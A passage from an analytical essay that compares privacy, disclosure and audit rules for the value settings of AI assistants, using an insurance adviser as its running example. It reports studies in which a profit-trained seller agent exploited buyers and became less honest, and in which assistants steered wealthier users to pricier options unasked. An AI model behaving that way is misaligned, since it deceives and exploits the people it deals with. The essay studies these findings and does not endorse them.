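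By 2026 several consumer services used versions of this design. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Meta built Private Processing for AI features in WhatsApp, and Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025. Moxie Marlinspike, who created the messaging app Signal, applied the idea to a whole chatbot, Confer.

Users still have to trust the chip, and that trust can be misplaced. In a 2025 attack called TEE.fail, researchers with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment extracted keys that let them forge attestations. Even a genuine attestation identifies only which program is running, so a program that sent the adviser's settings to her employer could pass the check unless someone had read its code and objected.

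An auditor could use the same technology to run a sealed program that reads the landlord's instructions and reports only whether they broke the rules. Unlike a proof about a number, the program could use a language model to judge an ambiguous phrase. But it would make mistakes, and nobody could correct them without opening the settings to see the phrase.

### When a proof becomes a receipt

The customer probably cares more about whether the adviser puts honesty ahead of sales than about whether her weight on commission is legal. Her assistant could prove this too, by showing that her weight on honesty minus her weight on sales is greater than zero. But it could give her manager the same kind of proof, so he could demand one showing that she puts sales ahead of honesty and punish her if she couldn't produce it. A few such proofs would also reveal her exact weights.

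A proof that her weight on commission is at most 7 doesn't have this problem, because every adviser who obeys the regulator can produce it. The assistant can therefore safely prove statements that are true of every permitted setting, provided it refuses to prove anything more specific. Such proofs are enough for a regulator enforcing a limit, but they don't help a customer choose between two advisers who both obey it.

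Cryptographers have tried to make proofs that convince only one person. A film of the game with the coloured balls wouldn't convince a stranger, since the two players could have agreed on the swaps beforehand. But it would convince him if he had written the list of swaps himself and kept it from the woman who had to spot them. Juels and colleagues found this weakness in a voting system whose designers had described its proof as non-transferable. Many practical systems also replace the back-and-forth with a single file, which is a receipt that convinces everyone who checks it.

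*Designated-verifier proofs*, which Markus Jakobsson and two colleagues introduced in 1996, are a partial answer. The adviser's assistant proves that either this adviser puts honesty before sales or whoever made the proof knows the customer's secret key. The customer hasn't given anyone the key, so the first half must be true. But the customer could have used the key to make an identical proof about any adviser, so if the customer forwards the proof to the manager, the manager has no reason to believe it.

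The manager could, however, give the adviser his own key and demand a proof designated for him, or he could pose as a customer. The assistant could refuse to make proofs for anyone but registered policyholders, but the manager might be a policyholder himself. Attested computing could also undo the protection. If the customer kept the key in a sealed chip that could show it had never made a false proof, the manager could trust the proof he received. He could also stand behind the adviser while she opened her settings. Rivest and Smith prefer polling stations to voting online or by post because officials can make sure that each voter is alone, a safeguard that an office lacks.

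### What answers give away

None of these methods hides what the assistant does, so someone who sees enough of its work may be able to infer a user's settings without opening them. Suppose the emails an assistant writes for an adviser mention a customer's existing cover 60 percent of the time if she puts honesty first and 50 percent of the time if she puts sales first. If her manager thinks both settings are equally likely, one email that mentions the cover raises the odds that she puts honesty first to only 1.2 to 1. If 150 out of 250 emails mention it, the odds are about 150 to 1. This assumes that he knows both percentages and that nothing else affects the emails.

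Language models make such inferences easier. For *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people chatted with an AI companion over several weeks, sending about 159 messages each. The companion's instructions didn't mention values. An AI model then read each person's chats and predicted their answers to the 57-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire. On a scale from 1 to 6, its predictions were exactly right 30 percent of the time and within one point 64 percent of the time. Random guesses would be exactly right 17 percent of the time and within one point no more than half the time. The model's ordering of values correlated at about 0.58 with people's own.

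The model often rated values low because participants had not mentioned them. One man rated his country's security 5, but the model gave it 2 for this reason. When he read the model's explanation, he began to doubt his own answer. In a blind comparison, five of the 20 participants thought the model's profile represented them better than the questionnaire did.

People also express different values to different people. In *Value Faces*, Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) used a model to infer separate value profiles from 18 people's chats with friends, relatives and colleagues. Using these profiles to match new conversations to the right contact doubled the odds of success compared with chance. With four contacts, for example, that would mean being right 40 percent of the time instead of 25. An employer who analysed the adviser's work emails might therefore learn which values she expresses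 to customers and still be wrong about what she wants at home.

AI models can infer people's politics from conversations about other things. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, on non-political posts by Republicans and Democrats. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its guesses that were right with the share of each group it identified, was 0.80 on Reddit and 0.69 on Debate.org. Random guessing would score 0.5. The Reddit users were popular members of partisan forums, so they may have been easier to classify than most people. Posts about religion revealed more about users' politics than posts about sports or music.

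Removing personal details from chats doesn't prevent this. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan and removed messages in which users stated facts such as their age or religion. A model from 2024 still identified users' countries with an F1 score of 0.86 and their gender with 0.76. When it got a user's country or gender right, it usually needed only the first 5 to 10 percent of their messages.

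The scores for beliefs are less impressive than they look. Among 212 Indian users, the model scored 0.71 on religion and 0.52 on voting preference. About 80 percent of Indians are Hindu, and if the sample had the same mix, a program that guessed "Hindu" for everyone would also score 0.71. Stereotypes caused many of the errors. The model misidentified nearly half the women as men, often because they asked about technical subjects, and got the age group wrong for everyone over 45.

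Conversations about health can reveal more. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) tested a model on 240 invented conversations. The model inferred an average of nine personal attributes from each. Its first guess was right 77 percent of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right 94 percent of the time. Real patients may disclose less than the invented ones did.

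An assistant's recommendations can also reveal what it has inferred. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to choose flights, health insurance and degree programmes for invented users who made identical requests. Eight consistently recommended more expensive options to wealthier users without being told to. The flights Claude Opus 4.8 chose for wealthier users cost $198 more on average. A travel agent who saw only the assistant's choices could therefore learn something about a user's income.

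Hiding one kind of information sometimes widened the gap. When Priyanshu and colleagues blocked details of users' jobs, GPT-5.5's gap for health insurance rose from $122 to $171 a month because the model relied more on the financial details that were still available. Blocking the financial details removed most of the gap. Sealing a value setting may likewise lead a counterparty's software to rely more on other clues, including misleading ones.

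A manager who relied on such clues might withhold a bonus from an adviser who had in fact set her assistant to put sales first. If the assistant were receipt-free, she couldn't prove him wrong.

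## What each rule would produce for the public, counterparties, deployers and regulators

If an insurance adviser puts sales first but her manager suspects she doesn't, she would want him to see her settings, whereas an adviser who puts honesty first would not want him to see hers. The same rule can help one adviser and harm the other, and its effect also depends on who else can see the settings.

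Nobody has yet tried any of the three rules on value settings, so predictions about them have uneven support. A few are based on direct evidence from experiments with AI agents or surveys of their users. Others are based on analogies with voting and political donations, and the rest on reasoning alone.

### The public

Suppose a newspaper wants to know whether insurers' assistants hide drawbacks from customers. Under a privacy rule, it can't see any adviser's settings, but its reporters can pose as customers. If one insurer's assistants mention customers' existing cover in 60 percent of replies and another's in 50 percent, 200 enquiries to each would be just enough to suggest that the gap isn't due to chance. The newspaper would learn which insurer treats customers better, but not why. By analogy with voting, advisers would probably choose more sincere settings than if everyone could read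 them.

A disclosure rule would let the newspaper count the settings directly. The count would be misleading if advisers with unpopular values left those values out of their settings, as some donors stopped giving when their neighbours could look them up (voting analogy). The newspaper needs only totals, but disclosure would also let anyone compile lists of names, such as every user in a town whose assistant follows Jewish dietary rules, and use them to harass people (reasoning).

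An auditor could give the newspaper rounded totals and keep the names secret. Readers would have to trust the figures. Some advisers would hold back if they didn't trust the auditor, just as some people don't vote because they doubt their ballot is secret.

### Counterparties and their agents

The insurance customer may have her own AI assistant, and a disclosure rule would let the insurer see its settings. If she has told it that she hates being uninsured and doesn't much mind the price, the insurer's software could quote her a higher premium. But the settings might also show that she would pay more of each claim herself in return for faster payouts, which could suit both sides.

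*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested how such knowledge affects AI agents by having ten models trade goods, haggle over a price and bid in auctions. Each agent tried to maximise its own gain. In the trading game, some agents knew nothing about the other side's preferences, some knew which goods it preferred, and some knew exactly how much it valued each one.

One example from the study shows how exact knowledge can do harm. Agent A has apples and values each apple at 45 and each pear at 55. Agent B has pears and values each pear at 5 and each apple at 95.

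| Swap | A's gain | B's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 apple for 1 pear | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 apples for 2 pears | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| 1 apple for 2 pears | 65 | 85 | 150 |

If each agent knows only that the other prefers what it has to offer, both can see that a larger equal swap is better. If A knows the exact values, it can also see that B would give up two pears for one apple. Compared with the best swap, A then gains 45 and B loses 95.

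The effect of moving from rankings to exact values varied by model. With two goods, it cut GPT-6 Sol's total gains from 98 to 91 percent of the maximum. In markets where the second agent had more room to exploit the first, the second gained 11 percentage points while the first lost more than 22. Claude Sonnet 5's total rose from 72 to 86 percent, and both sides benefited, because its agents proposed better swaps. With ten goods, where it is harder to find good swaps, exact values improved the results of nine of the ten models.

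Exact knowledge was more dangerous in haggling over a single price, where one side's gain is the other's loss. When a GPT-5.1 seller made the only offer, it got on average 69 percent of the gain from a deal if both sides knew only that a deal was possible, and 97 percent if they knew each other's limits. When the buyer made the only offer, knowing each other's limits reduced the seller's share from 27 percent to almost nothing. An insurer that quotes a fixed premium also makes the only offer, so it could use a customer's settings against her (direct evidence).

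In these cases both sides had the same information, but a disclosure rule might inform only the insurer. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) tested one-sided knowledge in *Used Car Salesbots?*, using five off-the-shelf models as buyers and sellers. When only the seller knew the other side's limit, the buyer still took 58 to 70 percent of the gain. Buyers who didn't know the seller's limit usually opened with offers below it, and the informed sellers made concessions instead of pressing their advantage.

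Training for profit removed this protection. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small, 8-billion-parameter model to earn as much as possible. One version, trained as a seller, used its knowledge of the buyer's limit so aggressively that the average price exceeded what the item was worth to the buyer. The training also made the sellers less honest, although it did not reward lying. Disclosure could therefore do little harm while insurers use general-purpose agents, but much more once they train agents to sell (direct evidence).

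*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the disclosure of values, because its agents saw a ranked summary of the other side's priorities. The agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, colour and warranty. Each side's result was scored from 0, the point at which it would walk away, to 1, its ideal deal. When both sides saw the summaries, their combined score rose from 1.096 to 1.148, about 5 percent. Buyers received all of this gain, and sellers did slightly worse than they had without the summaries.

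When only the seller saw the buyer's priorities, the buyer gained and the seller lost. Negotiations also failed more often, 22 percent of the time instead of 13. The sellers understood what the buyers wanted but tended to give it away without asking for enough in return. The main tests used a Qwen model from 2025, so newer agents may bargain harder. Showing compatible priorities can raise the total gain, but it doesn't guarantee that both sides share it (direct evidence).

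A privacy rule would not stop a seller's software from inferring a lot about the user. In Alavi and Nozari (2026), *When Agents Shop for You*, AI agents shopped for headphones on behalf of invented customers. Some agents received a description of the customer, such as a consultant who takes long flights, but no budget. Another model read their conversations with the seller's agent and estimated the most each customer would pay. The estimate rose by about $100 for every $100 increase in the customer's intended maximum. It rose by only $21 when the agents had a dollar budget, an order to keep it secret and no description.

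The agents in the first group revealed what kind of shopper they represented without disobeying anyone, because they asked the questions a frequent flyer would ask. Removing details such as the customer's job from the transcripts hardly changed the estimates. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) adds that an agent's response times and the size of its concessions can reveal its limits. A privacy rule would protect a secret budget better than it would protect a user whose assistant faithfully acts like her (direct evidence).

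Erdogan and colleagues also tested a confidential mediator, another copy of the same model, which proposed a trade to maximise the total gain. Each agent privately accepted or rejected it. Given exact values, the mediator came close to the maximum. In direct negotiation over the same goods, the agents did better with only rankings. This shows that an agreement can benefit from exact preferences that the two sides never reveal to each other (direct evidence). It supports only part of the case for an audit rule, because an auditor checks for misconduct rather than using people's preferences to arrange deals.

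An auditor who waits for complaints might miss many bad deals. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold goods for 69 of the company's employees during one week in December 2025. Stronger models got better prices, and employees with weaker ones didn't notice that they were getting worse deals, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. The insurance customer might likewise never suspect that her settings had raised her premium.

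### What people would let an assistant share

Users' acceptance of disclosure depends on how detailed and how identifying it is. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CIDER*, asked 169 people to judge nine versions of a message in each of several situations. The versions ranged from vague to very detailed and from anonymous to fully identified. People accepted 74 percent of the vague, anonymous messages but only 29 percent of the detailed, identified ones. All the situations involved sharing that broke a privacy norm, so acceptance might be higher in ordinary ones.

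This suggests that the insurer's advisers would object much less to a published total than to having their names published beside their full custom instructions. It is weaker evidence of how they would react to having their names published beside a short category, such as "customer first".

An assistant that decided for itself what to tell each counterparty would make many mistakes. After seeing a person's choices in six situations, GPT-5.4 correctly predicted 72 percent of that person's choices in a new one. If an adviser's assistant did no better, it would misjudge more than a quarter of such decisions (direct evidence).

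There is less evidence on which recipients people would accept. Tran and colleagues surveyed ChatGPT users and found that the type of recipient made no detectable difference. The users also said they would not give ChatGPT access to their emails, search history or devices in return for a premium subscription worth $200 a month. People may be more willing to give access when a real bonus depends on it, as it might for the adviser.

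### Employers and the tools they supply

An insurer has good reasons to control an assistant that writes in its name. It can forbid the assistant to give tax advice or promise payouts, and require it to mention the customer's right to cancel. The insurer can do this without reading any adviser's settings, by writing one instruction that takes priority over them and sampling the emails to see whether it works.

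One test of a legitimate limit is whether the insurer could have written it before hiring anyone. "Always mention existing cover" passes this test, but "Find out which advisers care more about honesty than sales" fails because it concerns the advisers' convictions.

Some settings reflect a user's private beliefs and also affect what customers are told. An adviser with a religious objection to interest might tell her assistant not to recommend savings policies. The insurer can fairly insist that customers hear about those policies, and it can add them to every relevant reply without asking why she excluded them. If the adviser can't work on those terms, she can decide whether to explain her objection.

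Under a privacy rule, the insurer could set such limits but could not look up her reasons. Tools like Microsoft's, which let administrators search what Copilot has inferred about an employee, would have to exclude value settings and inferences about values (reasoning). Technical staff would find some faults harder to trace, though they could ask her to run the assistant on its default settings to see whether the fault disappeared. Her manager would still have her emails and sales figures, so a serious threat of dismissal might work (voting analogy).

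A rule that disclosed advisers' settings to customers would also disclose them to the manager. He would gain the most power over advisers who had no comparable job to go to, just as open voting gave Chilean landlords the most power over workers in that position (voting analogy).

The effects of an audit rule depend largely on who the auditor is. An outside auditor could report that some assistants omit a legally required notice, without naming the advisers, and the insurer could correct the instruction for everyone. If the insurer did the audit itself, it would learn nearly as much about its staff as under a disclosure rule (reasoning).

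### When disclosure is optional

Letting each adviser choose whether to show her settings, an apparent compromise between privacy and disclosure, can lead to unravelling, as it did for the five colleagues whose manager drew conclusions from silence. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analysed this process in 1981 for sellers who could prove the quality of their goods. We can see when the unravelling stops by putting a price on each setting.

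Suppose a manager has four advisers, each with a different setting, and would pay a bonus of $1,000 for "sales only", $800 for "sales first", $500 for "balanced" and $100 for "honesty first". The provider can certify a setting, so nobody can fake one. The manager pays each adviser who doesn't disclose a setting the average of the bonuses for all those who haven't disclosed theirs.

| Step | Still silent | Bonus for silence | Who gains by revealing |
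|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All four | $600 | "Sales only" and "sales first" |
| 2 | "Balanced" and "honesty first" | $300 | "Balanced" |
| 3 | "Honesty first" | $100 | Nobody |

An adviser's right to keep her settings private doesn't help her once every other adviser has given up that right. The legal scholar Scott Peppet drew this conclusion about personal data in 2011, when car insurers had begun to offer discounts to drivers who agreed to be monitored.

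The process stops early if an adviser would lose more than she gains by revealing her settings. Suppose each adviser would pay $250 to keep her settings private, perhaps because they mention her family. At first only the "sales only" adviser reveals hers, since she gains $400. The average for the other three is then about $467, so the "sales first" adviser gains $333 by revealing hers and does so too. The average for the last two is $300. The "balanced" adviser would gain only $200 by revealing hers, so she stays silent, and the manager can't tell her from the adviser who puts honesty first.

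Disclosure can also stop partway if some people have nothing to reveal. Suppose there are six more advisers who have never written a setting, and each would get $600 if the manager knew that. After the two keenest sellers reveal their settings, the average for the remaining eight advisers is $525, and the adviser whose setting is "balanced" has no reason to reveal it. But if the provider also certified blank settings, the six would ask for certificates to get their $600, and the other two would be exposed as before.

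A provider could therefore protect advisers by refusing to certify settings, or by certifying only that a setting is within legal limits. If customers, rather than the manager, rewarded advisers, the adviser who puts honesty first would be the first to reveal their setting, and the one who cares only about sales would be the last to be exposed.

How far real offices would follow this sequence is a matter of reasoning alone. Colleagues might, for instance, agree to stay silent together.

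### Parents and schools

Parents have a duty to protect their children that managers don't have towards employees, and a 13-year-old may not recognise a danger. A rule that hid everything from parents would be hard to defend. Current products give parents some control over a teenager's assistant without letting them read what she tells it.

In August 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI automatically places users in this version if they give an age in that range or its system estimates that they are under 18, according to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. Parental controls are separate and require both parent and teenager to agree to link their accounts, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens*.

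According to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, a parent can then set hours when his daughter can't use ChatGPT, block image generation, or stop the assistant from using her saved memories. She can see these settings but can't change them while the accounts are linked. He can't read her conversations. If OpenAI's systems detect signs of serious self-harm, trained reviewers look at the case and may alert him, sharing only what he needs to support her safety. He also gets an alert if OpenAI bans her account over conversations about violence.

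Suppose a father wants his 15-year-old daughter's assistant to follow the family's religion. With OpenAI's parental controls, he could turn off its use of saved memories, which might remove a preference he disliked, but he wouldn't see what the preference was. He can't manage her custom instructions, though he could ask to see her phone. She could unlink their accounts, but OpenAI would tell him, and he might suspect she was hiding something.

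This arrangement roughly combines a privacy rule for beliefs with an audit rule for safety. No one has tested whether it makes teenagers more candid. The arrangement also depends on the controls working. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reports that in November 2025 the Family Online Safety Institute found delays and other weaknesses in an earlier version.

Schools need to know less about a pupil's values than parents do. A teacher who wants the assistant to explain algebra without doing the homework can set that limit for the whole class without knowing that one pupil asks it for advice that fits his faith. But an institution on OpenAI's Edu plan can obtain the text of conversations, so it may see more than a parent can. Limiting schools to feature controls and safety alerts would reverse this (reasoning). Publishing pupils' settings would reveal them to classmates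 as well as teachers, and pupils with unpopular values would probably hide them (voting analogy).

### Regulators

A regulator that checks only for unlawful conduct would want to know whether a landlord's assistant rejects tenants because of their religion, not whether the landlord is religious. Under a privacy rule, it could test large landlords by sending them applications that differ only in the applicant's religion, but it would often miss a landlord who lets a single flat (reasoning). Under a disclosure rule, that landlord would have a reason to disguise his instruction or to retype it in each chat instead of saving it (reasoning). An audit rule would let the regulator inspect his settings with a judge's permission, as British courts can trace a disputed ballot (voting analogy). The regulator would also need logs of those settings, which the law doesn't always require.

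A state that prescribes values would use the same powers differently. China is the clearest example, although much of what it prohibits is also illegal elsewhere. Its main rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. Providers that find users breaking the law with their services must act and report it to the authorities.

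China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) says enforcement has intensified, driven by requirements to label AI-generated content and new rules for particular sectors. People's Daily Online's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that by September a national campaign had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against over 49,000 accounts. The campaign's targets included false information, impersonation and content that harms children. These figures don't show how many cases concerned political opinions.

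On 15 July 2026, China also began regulating services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. Providers may not generate content that panders excessively to users, makes them emotionally dependent or damages their real relationships (香港中通社, *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法*, 2026). Customer service and work assistants are exempt unless they offer such interaction. The insurance adviser's work assistant would probably be exempt in China, but the rules would cover a companion app she talked to at home.

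All these rules work mainly through the provider. A regulator doesn't need to read a user's settings if the provider has to stop its models from following them. If the adviser tells her assistant at home to favour independent trade unions over official ones, a privacy rule could keep her request secret, but it wouldn't make the assistant carry it out (reasoning).

Providers may also remove more than the rules require. Российская газета's *Китай ужесточает контроль над ИИ* (2026) reports that China's largest developers began switching off AI characters before the July rules took effect. If a state held providers responsible for users' value settings, some might remove the settings (reasoning).

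A disclosure rule would give officials in such a state a list of dissenters without a search, and an audit rule would give them a procedure for finding those not on it. Requiring a judge's permission offers little protection if the law forbids the opinion itself, because the judge would be legally correct to grant it. The safeguards that protect the landlord's lawful opinions in one country would therefore allow officials in another to search for the adviser's unlawful ones (reasoning).

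One kind of state can also replace the other, so records that one government collected to fight housing discrimination could help the next one find political opponents (reasoning).

### The rules compared

| Audience | Privacy rule | Disclosure rule | Audit rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Settings more sincere, but unseen (voting analogy) | Minority values under-reported (voting analogy) | Totals that readers must take on trust (reasoning) |
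| Counterparties | Behaviour still reveals preferences (direct evidence) | Rankings can raise joint gains; exact limits invite exploitation (direct evidence) | A confidential mediator can find better deals (direct evidence); an auditor can look for misconduct (reasoning) |
| Employers | Can limit tools without learning convictions (reasoning) | More power over dependent staff (voting analogy) | Little insight into individuals if the auditor is independent (reasoning) |
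| Parents and schools | Can limit features without reading chats (current practice for parents) | Pupils hide unpopular values (voting analogy) | Safety alerts without full access (current practice for parents) |
| Regulators that police conduct | Find patterns, miss single cases (reasoning) | Offenders disguise instructions (reasoning) | Can investigate one person (voting analogy) |
| Regulators that prescribe values | Can still control providers (reasoning) | Get a list of dissenters (reasoning) | Can search for forbidden opinions (reasoning) |
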